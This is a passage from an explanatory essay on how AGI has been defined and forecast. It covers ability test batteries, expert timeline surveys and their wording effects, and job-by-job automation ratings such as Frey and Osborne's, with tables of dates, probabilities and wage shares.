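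Their tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) just under 60 percent, though GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Hendrycks and his colleagues objected to economic definitions for much the same reason that Muehlhauser was uneasy about his exams. No individual can do most of the work in an economy, so a definition based on that work doesn't describe a human level of intelligence. Many jobs also require specialized know-how that an intelligent person may never have learned. A bright history teacher, for example, may not know how to rewire a house.

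They also wanted to distinguish mental ability from labor market outcomes, and did not offer their score as a forecast of automation. They left out physical skill because they were measuring only the mind. Brynjolfsson, who had criticized Nilsson's goal three years earlier, was a co-author.

Like Hernández-Orallo's list of abilities, the battery can help explain why a machine fails at a job. If a model working as a receptionist is no better after a month because it has forgotten every patient and correction, its builders can see from its long-term memory score what to work on. In 2012, Adams and colleagues thought a comprehensive measure of this kind was practically impossible. The battery's ten equally weighted scores may not be fine-grained by their standards, but they are far more informative than a pass or a fail.

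The weights are hard to defend, however. Speed counts as much as reasoning only because ten equal shares are simple. A model could also score 90 percent with no long-term memory, roughly the problem that the 2012 roadmap had with its fourteen areas. Hendrycks and his colleagues themselves warned that a total score can hide a crippling weakness.

A more fundamental problem is that psychologists developed the theory by testing people, whose abilities tend to correlate in ways that a machine's may not. If a machine scored 100 percent on the battery but couldn't learn to run a hotel or assist a lawyer, most people would suspect that the battery had missed something. Researchers would have to try the machine in such jobs to find out whether it could learn them.

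## How expert surveys turned jobs into a forecasting milestone

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that a court could apply, while people who survey AI researchers need one that hundreds of respondents will understand in the same way after reading a sentence or two. Since 2012, several surveys have used questions about jobs instead of asking when machines will be as intelligent as people. Two researchers could agree about everything machines will be able to do in 2050 and still give different dates for when machines will match human intelligence.

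### Why forecasters chose jobs

In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when they expected computers to have intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes his poll and several later ones. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years, and another 50 said it would never happen. The "never" answers are hard to interpret, because someone who expected machines to do every job in the economy could still have said "never" if she thought that human intelligence included a sense of humor and that machines would never have one.

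Other surveys named more definite events. In 2009 researchers asked 21 people at an AGI conference about three of them. The typical respondent gave even odds that a machine would pass a third-grade exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. People could recognize each of these events fairly easily, but none covers much of what humans do.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 senior members of the field when they expected "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found these answers very difficult to compare with other forecasts. The question was ambiguous, and "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2400.

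Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, wanted a question that would not put people off answering. They thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" was elusive and provoked resistance. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because researchers associated such terms with particular groups and opinions. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical ...".

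This definition lets respondents check their answers against jobs they know. Even without a theory of intelligence, they can consider when a machine might do what nurses and plumbers do.

### Most professions and a typical human

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They asked 549 people and got 170 replies. The AGI group had the highest response rate, at 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the most-cited authors and 10 percent for the Greek association.

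The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075, assuming that no major disruption held science back. The average date for a 50 percent chance was much later, 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very distant ones. Respondents could also tick "never", which twenty-eight chose for the 90 percent date, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their figures.

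People who thought the subject was foolish may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for this bias, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded, too few to show whether the bias existed.

Müller and Bostrom later thought their definition should have specified what "most" meant and whether it referred to professions or the people who work in them. Under this definition, as under OpenAI's, the two counts can differ widely because some occupations employ far more people than others.

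One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. The complaint has merit, because a typical human would perform surgery badly, and a machine that did it equally badly would satisfy the definition's literal wording. Most respondents presumably compared the machine with a typical surgeon, but the definition did not specify that comparison.

Walsh reused the definition in early 2017. He suspected that AGI enthusiasts had made the earlier survey's predicted dates too early, since 72 of its 170 replies came from people at AGI conferences. His sample included 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Most of the readers were probably not experts.

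The median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts, and 2039 among the readers. The readers' median was almost the same as that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared.

His suspicion about the enthusiasts was probably only part of the explanation. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050, still eleven years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. Walsh's respondents also judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before they answered the HLMI question, and thinking about so many particular jobs may have made HLMI seem further away. But the newspaper-style audience did the same exercise and still answered 2039, so it can't have had that effect on everyone.

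### Every task and every occupation

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports the results. Grace's team kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning from most professions to every task, so that machines reach HLMI when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

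A smaller group of respondents answered questions about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. Machines reach this milestone when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning people could build machines to do any of them better and more cheaply than human workers.

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the conditions for both milestones in those years. The machines had to work without human help. Respondents had to ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", the distinction Nilsson had drawn when he amended his test.

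Despite the resemblance, there is no good evidence that the forecasters got the idea from Nilsson. Grace and colleagues wrote that they had consulted all previous surveys of AI experts and based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's. None of these papers from 2016 and 2017 cites Nilsson. Müller and Bostrom cite the 2012 roadmap that adopted his goal, but only as a source on the term "artificial general intelligence".

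Of the two milestones, FAOL is closer to the employment test, but it is much harder to reach than a perfect score on that test. Nilsson asked for acceptable work and left out cost, whereas FAOL requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. FAOL is also all-or-nothing. A machine that could do every job on Nilsson's list of 1,500 except repairing small engines would score 99.9 percent on his test, but FAOL would not have been reached.

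Grace and colleagues pointed out that the new HLMI was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so they expected earlier surveys to give earlier dates, other things being equal. But their survey's median date for a 50 percent chance was 2057, slightly earlier than the 2061 that Walsh's AI experts had given for the easier milestone. Raising the standard from most professions to every task seems to have made little difference to the answers, perhaps because respondents had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the exact definition.

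A different choice of words, however, made an enormous difference.

| Survey | HLMI (every task), 50% chance | FAOL (every occupation), 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates in the table combine all respondents' answers, so the 2016 survey's date for HLMI differs from the median of 2057. Grace and colleagues originally put that survey's date for FAOL at 2138, 122 years after the survey, and the later journal paper gives 2136.

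The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey had 2,778 because the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. The forecast dates for both milestones moved significantly earlier between the surveys, over a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, but were still about seventy years apart.

### Why the dates should be close

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can probably do every occupation too, since even deciding what to do next is arguably a task.

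Grace originally meant "task" to include whole occupations, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee. HLMI would then require everything that FAOL does, plus any tasks that don't belong to an occupation, so it should arrive no earlier than FAOL. But respondents in all three surveys expected HLMI more than sixty years before FAOL.

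The answers about individual jobs are just as odd. In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. For their own occupation, AI researcher, the median estimate was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023 respondents still expected HLMI to arrive before surgery and AI research were automated. Taken literally, this means that people will still be better, or at least cheaper, at surgery after machines have surpassed them at every task.

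Grace's team randomly assigned each respondent to questions about either HLMI or FAOL, so different people gave the two dates, and no single researcher necessarily held contradictory beliefs. But random assignment makes the groups similar, and a gap of seventy years is far too large to come from chance differences between them.

### The proposed explanations

The order of the questions differed between the groups. People in the HLMI group considered a few tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, before they reached the question about every task. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable and estimated a date for it. They gave a date for all occupations only after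 these questions.

Someone who has just named the hardest job she can think of and predicted that machines will first do it in 2100 can't sensibly say that they will do all jobs by 2050. The HLMI group wasn't asked to think of the hardest task, and some of them may have taken "every task" to mean tasks roughly like the examples they had just seen, most of which respondents expected machines to manage fairly soon.

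The instructions also differed in that only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL dates could be later because respondents expected a war or other catastrophe to interrupt research. The former AI Impacts employee doubts this, since most people probably didn't read the wording closely enough to notice the missing assumption. A disruption would also have to be very severe to delay AI by seventy years, and Covid did not delay it by even a decade.

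Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, suggest that some respondents may have thought about physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks. This is plausible, because "machine intelligence" sounds like something that happens in a computer, while surgeons and truck drivers have to move things. If this were the main explanation, though, we would expect respondents to name mostly physical jobs as the last to be automated.

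Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents thought would be among the hardest to automate. The largest category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Most of these jobs depend much less on physical skill than roofing or cleaning, although healthcare includes surgeons and some scientists work with their hands. The respondents apparently thought work like their own belonged in this group.

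Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, so some people may have estimated when employers would stop hiring humans. On this reading, machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply by about 2047, but employers would keep paying people to do some of them for another seventy years. That could happen in a few occupations where customers prefer a person, but it seems unlikely that most respondents had this in mind.

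The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with how people imagine a task. If tasks are narrow and clearly specified, a machine could do every task on a list and still fail at the job. A hotel manager might have a list of forty duties, but she is also responsible for anything else that goes wrong.

A reader who commented under *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suspected that some researchers chose very late dates because they did not want to admit that humans could hand control to machines. The reader reasoned that automating all work would have this result because it would include automating management and political decisions. The reader also argued that a company whose chief executive was the last human employee would be slower than a fully automated rival, so competition would quickly eliminate that job too.

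None of the surveys provides enough evidence to choose between these explanations. The question order probably explains a good part of the gap, because it would produce a gap in this direction and everyone in the FAOL group got the questions in that order. A future survey could test this by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the list of occupations. Two other checks suggested in the essay are to ask the same people both questions and to see whether respondents who happened to get harder sample tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

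### How much the dates depend on arithmetic

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions produce three points on a curve that shows how the probability a person assigns to the milestone rises over time.

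Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves:

combined probability by year t = (sum of every respondent's probability by year t) ÷ (number of respondents)

The published date is the year when this average reaches 50 percent.

The two ways of asking give different results, though they should give the same one. In 2023 the people who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference is much smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it shows that many researchers had no settled forecast to report.

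The fitted curves matter most for distant dates. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 5 percent chance within 10 years, 10 percent within 20 and 25 percent within 50. She hasn't said when the chance will reach 50 percent, so that date depends on the shape of the curve. A gamma curve also always approaches 100 percent, even if she thinks some occupations will never be automatable. The 2023 survey's date for FAOL was 93 years away, well beyond the longest fixed period in the survey, so it is much less reliable than the date for HLMI.

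The early dates depend less on extrapolation and are much closer together. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. For a government that wants to know how soon it might have to deal with machines that can do every job, this ten-year difference is probably more useful than the seventy-year one.

### Quoting one number

The 2023 survey can be summarized as "Researchers expect AGI by 2047" or as "Researchers expect AGI by 2116". A reader might change her career plans if she saw the earlier date, but would probably leave the problem to later generations if she saw only the later one. The former AI Impacts employee found that most people who report on the surveys mention only the HLMI date, 2047. The employee was also comfortable rounding 2116 to "maybe never", because the survey measures anything after 2100 so poorly.

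*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgments involved in fitting and averaging the curves, and combines the two groups' answers into a single date, 2073. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who believes that the questions describe the same event and doesn't know which wording works better. But it is 26 years later than one group's answer and 43 years earlier than the other's, and a reader who sees only 2073 can't tell that the groups disagreed.

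Grace and colleagues drew a third estimate from the survey by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. This is only a weak reason to prefer the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area, such as translation, is easier than doing every task.

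The FAOL date is the best starting point for forecasting the employment test because it is about occupations, but it is a late estimate because its standard is stricter. It is also a date for the last job. Truck drivers and retail salespeople had much earlier dates in all three surveys, and machines could score 90 percent decades before 2116, even if that is the forecast date for doing every job.

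Quoting both dates, with the wording of each question, would be better than choosing whichever date suits the argument, and it takes only one more sentence.

### Forecasts up to 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". The same page defends the survey's methods, convincingly on most points. The team wrote to every author it could find at the chosen venues, kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to reply, and paid participants. In 2023, 15 percent of those contacted took part, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The most skipped question was about how many years it would take to automate AI researchers, but 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

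These precautions make it more likely that the respondents represent the field, but they can't fix a question that respondents understand in different ways. The team had tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, but the gap between HLMI and FAOL persisted.

Meanwhile the name HLMI acquired another meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of professions or cost. The median date among people who took the project's previous forecasting survey was 2030. The 17-year gap between this date and the 2047 from Grace's survey doesn't show that opinion moved by that much, because the definition leaves out physical work and the people who choose to take a forecasting survey may differ considerably from conference authors.

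Good short-term forecasts don't show whose long-term dates are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, used a much more detailed definition in a survey in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

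This wording addresses several complaints about earlier surveys. It specifies the kind of worker the system has to beat, so respondents don't have to decide what a typical human is. The panel compares the system with how people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't shift as jobs change. Respondents also don't have to guess whether physical work counts.

This definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the employment test in some ways and harder in others. Only five of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly desk-based, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most of them. The system could also leave out a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, whereas Nilsson's test requires the whole job. But the definition requires machines to outperform nine out of ten professionals, which Nilsson never required.

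The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 percent. It then asked when this would happen, if it happened at all. The median expert said by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

Experts gave a 50 percent chance of agreement by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which moves the date with an even chance from 2050 to roughly the late 2050s. This is only an approximation, since it multiplies medians from separate questions, but it is closer to what most readers would take "experts expect AGI by 2050" to mean.

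The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. An expert who was sure that a system would meet the definition in 2035 might still choose a later year if she expected half her colleagues to take longer to agree. Some delay is likely, because checking the definition properly would mean comparing the system with strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

Recent progress gives some reason to treat the panel's dates as cautious. The experts also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was an hour and a half. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organization METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most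 of the improvement the experts expected by the end of the year had come in under three weeks. But this is one benchmark in software, where AI is unusually strong, and a definition that covers every non-physical occupation is met only when AI can do the ones it is worst at.

The expert dates of 2047 in Grace's 2023 survey and 2050 in the 2026 panel are close, but they are forecasts of different events by different people. Only one is conditional on the event happening this century. The table gives the wording behind each date.

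| Survey | Milestone | Standard | Median or combined date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI: most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh, 2017 | HLMI: most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI experts); 2065 (robotics experts) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI: every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
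| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | FAOL: every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | HLMI: every cognitive task | Better than humans | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI: at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 2050 (experts), if most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists |

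## Rating every occupation on a list

Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers about all occupations at once, or about a few examples such as truck drivers and surgeons. To calculate Nilsson's fraction, someone has to judge every job on the list separately. Testing machines in 1,500 workplaces would be slow and very expensive, so researchers have mostly judged from job descriptions.

### What O*NET records

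The descriptions usually come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Nilsson took job titles from America's Job Bank, while O*NET also describes the work each job involves. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, or roughly twenty tasks for each occupation it covers in detail.

Most of the ratings come from surveys of people who do the work. Each task is rated on how relevant it is to the occupation, how important it is and how often workers do it. Other ratings cover 52 abilities, from finger dexterity to originality, and many skills and areas of knowledge.

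Each ability has one score for importance and another for level. Manual dexterity is important to both a fruit packer and a heart surgeon, but the surgeon needs far more of it. The level scale comes with examples to help people rate consistently. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

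*The O*NET content model*, a paper on the database, praises its scope and large samples of workers but finds gaps, duplication and vaguely worded questions. The descriptions can also become outdated as the work changes. In September 2026, O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) announced that a future release would add remote work and screen exposure to the working conditions it covers. Both would help identify jobs that a machine without a body could do.

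A more basic problem is that the database describes what jobs require of people. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, note that it leaves out everyday activities such as dressing and grocery shopping, presumably because nearly every worker can do them. Davis made the same complaint about exams. A machine might have every ability that O*NET lists for a receptionist and still lack one that the job requires but the database omits.

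### From 70 labels to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, produced the best-known rating of a whole list. They started with the 903 occupations in the 2010 version of O*NET, then merged some and dropped others to match the official employment figures, which left 702.

They worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing ones they felt sure about. They read each job description and list of tasks, and asked whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the work if it had enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Dishwashers, paralegals and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, waiters and housekeeping cleaners got a 0.

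To extend these judgments to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings for things they thought machines were bad at. Three covered perceiving and handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

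They then fitted a statistical classifier to the 70 labeled occupations. It calculates a score, *f*, from an occupation's nine ratings and converts the score into a probability:

probability that machines could do the occupation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent, and a score of −2 gives 12 percent. The classifier, a Gaussian process, has no fixed formula for *f*. It works on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, so a rating can matter a great deal in some kinds of job and hardly at all in others.

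Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and one labeled 0, it assigned the higher probability to the one labeled 1 about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the classifier could reproduce their own judgments. If they were wrong about dishwashers, for example, the classifier would have learned the mistake.

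Finally, Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and labelled those with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk". These occupations accounted for 47 percent of US employment in 2010. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to take over this work within "a decade or two", but they did not predict how much of it employers would automate.

All 22 of Nilsson's sample jobs have a close match on their list.

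| Probability | Nilsson's sample jobs, with the 2013 ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or more (12 jobs) | Receptionist 0.96; library assistant 0.95; paralegal 0.94; small engine repairer 0.93; retail salesperson 0.92; tour guide 0.91; farm and nursery worker 0.87; proofreader 0.84; security guard 0.84; machine assembler 0.82; dishwasher 0.77; roofer's helper 0.72 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 (4 jobs) | Housekeeping cleaner 0.69; computer programmer 0.48; home health aide 0.39; hand packer 0.38 |
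| Below 0.3 (6 jobs) | Geographer 0.25; financial examiner 0.17; meeting planner 0.037; marriage counselor 0.014; sales engineer 0.004; lodging manager 0.004 |

Like Nilsson, Frey and Osborne asked about whole jobs and about capability, not adoption. But Nilsson wanted to know which jobs machines can do now, while the 2013 probabilities are forecasts over an unspecified number of years and did not require any machine to demonstrate the work. The 12 out of 22 is therefore not a score on the employment test. In 2013 no robot could have replaced a restaurant's dishwasher, and in Artificial Analysis's 2026 test language models could still hardly load a rack.

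Some of the ratings also look odd now. The list gave small engine repair almost twice the probability it gave computer programming, but AI has since become unusually strong at software, while robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects. The list also rates tour guides at 0.91 and travel guides at 0.057. A travel guide may organize a long expedition, but it is hard to believe the two jobs differ that much.

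### Problems with the labels

*Behind the headline number*, by the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), examines the method step by step and finds most of its problems in the hand labels. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1, for example, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing workers and advising managers on changes to the company's operations. Coelli and Borland also objected to the assumption that enough data would be available. Collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so this assumption left out some of the work a machine would have to do.

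They also found that the classifier gave higher probabilities to jobs that need more dexterity, though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation. The dexterity ratings were almost unrelated to the 70 labels. The classifier did treat persuasion and originality as obstacles, and jobs that require skilled hands tend to require less of both, so it rated many of them as easy to automate. This probably explains the 0.93 for engine repairers.

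The 47 percent also depends heavily on the cutoff of 0.7, which nothing about the occupations themselves justifies. Coelli and Borland recalculated the figure with slightly different employment data and got 64 percent at a cutoff of 0.5, 48 percent at 0.7, and 31 percent at 0.9.

Another possible objection is that people with the same job title do different work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used workers' own reports of their tasks and estimated in 2017 that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland doubted that differences between workers explained much of the drop from the earlier, higher estimate. The workers' reports covered only 39 broad groups of occupations, which blurred many of the differences between occupations that had produced that estimate.

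Coelli and Borland then compared the ratings with what happened to US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7 percent in the high-risk occupations and 11 percent in the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The exact probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, with occupations rated 1 growing 6.6 percentage points less than those rated 0. But most of this gap disappeared once they controlled for an older classification, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly manual or mental. Personal care aides had a probability of 0.74, yet their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

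These figures are good evidence against using the 2013 ratings to predict employment over five years. They are much weaker evidence about what machines can do, since demand for care could have doubled the number of aides whether or not a machine could do their job. Five years is also shorter than the decade or two that Frey and Osborne had in mind. Somebody would have to test machines on the work itself to check whether the ratings were right about capability.

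### Asking more people

If the 70 labels were the weak point, one remedy was to ask more people for them. In a 2017 survey, Walsh asked AI experts, robotics experts and readers of a news website which of the same occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. He gave them links to descriptions of the work.

| Who labeled the 70 occupations | Average number at risk |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's group | 37 |
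| 473 non-experts | 36.5 |
| 200 AI experts | 31.1 |
| 101 robotics experts | 29.0 |

The experts were somewhat more cautious than Frey and Osborne. The robotics experts gave the lowest average, but the difference between them and the AI experts could easily be due to chance.

The AI experts disagreed widely about how many occupations were at risk. The standard deviation was 10.8, so it was normal for one expert to put 20 occupations at risk and another 42. Two experts who both chose 31 might also have chosen different ones. A large sample gives a stable average, but the experts could share a mistake, and Walsh pointed out that there was no list of correct answers to check their ratings against.

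The OECD tried the opposite approach, with a few experts and a lot of discussion. In July 2022 it asked 12 computer scientists about 13 practical tasks from German and American vocational exams, such as giving a manicure, perming hair and machining a metal part. Each expert rated their confidence that AI could do each task, from 0 to 100 percent, and a week later they discussed the results online for three hours. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes what went wrong.

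At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine of the 13 tasks, answering yes to four and no to five. They were split on the other four. Seven out of 12 is a low standard for agreement, and confidence varied widely between experts. Hernández-Orallo, who took part, averaged 30 percent across the tasks, while another expert averaged 73 percent.

Much of the disagreement arose because experts interpreted the question differently. Some pictured a general-purpose robot and others a machine built for one task, which might work well but cost far more than a person. They also had to guess at the working conditions. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, and the experts weren't told whether the part belonged to a cup or a car. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because they were easier or because the descriptions left out the difficult steps. Several experts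 knew so little about hairdressing or metalwork that they looked the jobs up online.

That September the OECD showed the experts videos of the work and asked them to rate AI on separate capabilities, such as navigation and fine motor skills, instead of on whole tasks. The videos helped, but the new scales confused the experts so much that many answered "don't know". The project then decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks and to explore rating AI using O*NET's concrete examples of each ability level. By then the original ratings were going out of date, because ChatGPT had come out a few months after the experts gave them.

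Dorsey and Oppler had proposed a more practical way to organize such ratings in another chapter for the OECD. A typical professional exam has about 160 questions, so rating AI on an exam for each of O*NET's roughly 1,000 occupations would take 160,000 judgments. They suggested choosing one occupation from each of 16 career clusters, which would reduce the number to 2,560. Psychologists who study work and people who do the jobs would join the computer scientists on the panels to provide knowledge of the occupations.

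They also warned that experts could agree on the ratings and still be wrong, and that researchers would have to compare the ratings with what AI systems do when they attempt the work. This seems right, even for better panels. A panel can save money by ruling out jobs that are clearly beyond current machines, but researchers still need to test AI systems on the close cases.

A more recent approach uses records of what people do with AI. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to O*NET's work activities. They scored each occupation by how much of its work appeared in the conversations and how well the chatbot handled it. Proofreaders and geographers were near the top, while dishwashers, housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers were near the bottom. Several of these jobs had almost the opposite ratings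 in 2013, when Frey and Osborne put geographers well below dishwashers.

The Microsoft scores have the advantage of being based on work that people actually gave to a machine. But they measure how much of an occupation overlaps with that work, not whether AI could do all of it, and the researchers found no occupation in which AI was performing every activity. A chatbot also can't wash dishes, so physical jobs were bound to score low regardless of what robots could do. A high score for geographers means that a chatbot can help with much of their work, but to pass Nilsson's test a machine would have to do the job itself.

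### Counting occupations, workers or wages

People who agree on which jobs machines can do could still report very different fractions, depending on what they count. Nilsson counted each occupation once. Frey and Osborne counted workers, and OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" suggests counting wages.

Five of Nilsson's jobs show how much this matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025, gives the employment figures for four of them and the pay of planners and managers. WageDex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay (2026)* (2026) gives the median pay of aides for the same month, and the cleaners' pay is a Bureau of Labor Statistics average for 2024. The number of cleaners and the pay of salespersons are round assumptions, but any plausible figures would give the same pattern.

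| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aide (including personal care aides) | 4,306,000 | $35,800 | $154.1 billion |
| Retail salesperson | 3,900,000 | $37,000 (assumed) | $144.3 billion |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 800,000 (assumed) | $36,180 | $28.9 billion |
| Meeting and convention planner | 143,000 | $66,520 | $9.5 billion |
| Lodging manager | 43,000 | $78,740 | $3.4 billion |
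| All five | 9,192,000 | | $340.2 billion |

Suppose machines can do the planner's and the lodging manager's jobs but none of the others. They can then do two of the five occupations, or 40 percent. But these two occupations account for only 2 percent of the workers (about 186,000 of 9.2 million) and just under 4 percent of the wages (about $12.9 billion of $340.2 billion). If machines can instead do the jobs of aides and salespersons, the share of occupations is still 40 percent, but the shares of workers and wages are very different.

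| Jobs machines can do | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and lodging manager | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Home health aide and retail salesperson | 40% | 89% | 88% |

The share of occupations is the best of these for Nilsson's purpose. He was using jobs as a sample of human abilities, and planning a convention doesn't take less ability because few people do it for a living. The share of workers is more useful to a government that wants to know how many people machines could compete with. The share of wages is more useful to an investor or a tax office, because it shows how much of employers' current labor spending could go to machines. But it is a poor guide to how much the work matters, because a home health aide earns less than half as much as a lodging manager.

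An example with five jobs of such different sizes exaggerates the problem. On Frey and Osborne's full list, 320 of the 702 occupations, or 46 percent, had a probability of 0.7 or more, and they employed 47 percent of workers. The share of occupations and the share of workers could still differ widely for a while if machines learned the common jobs long before the rare ones, or the other way around.

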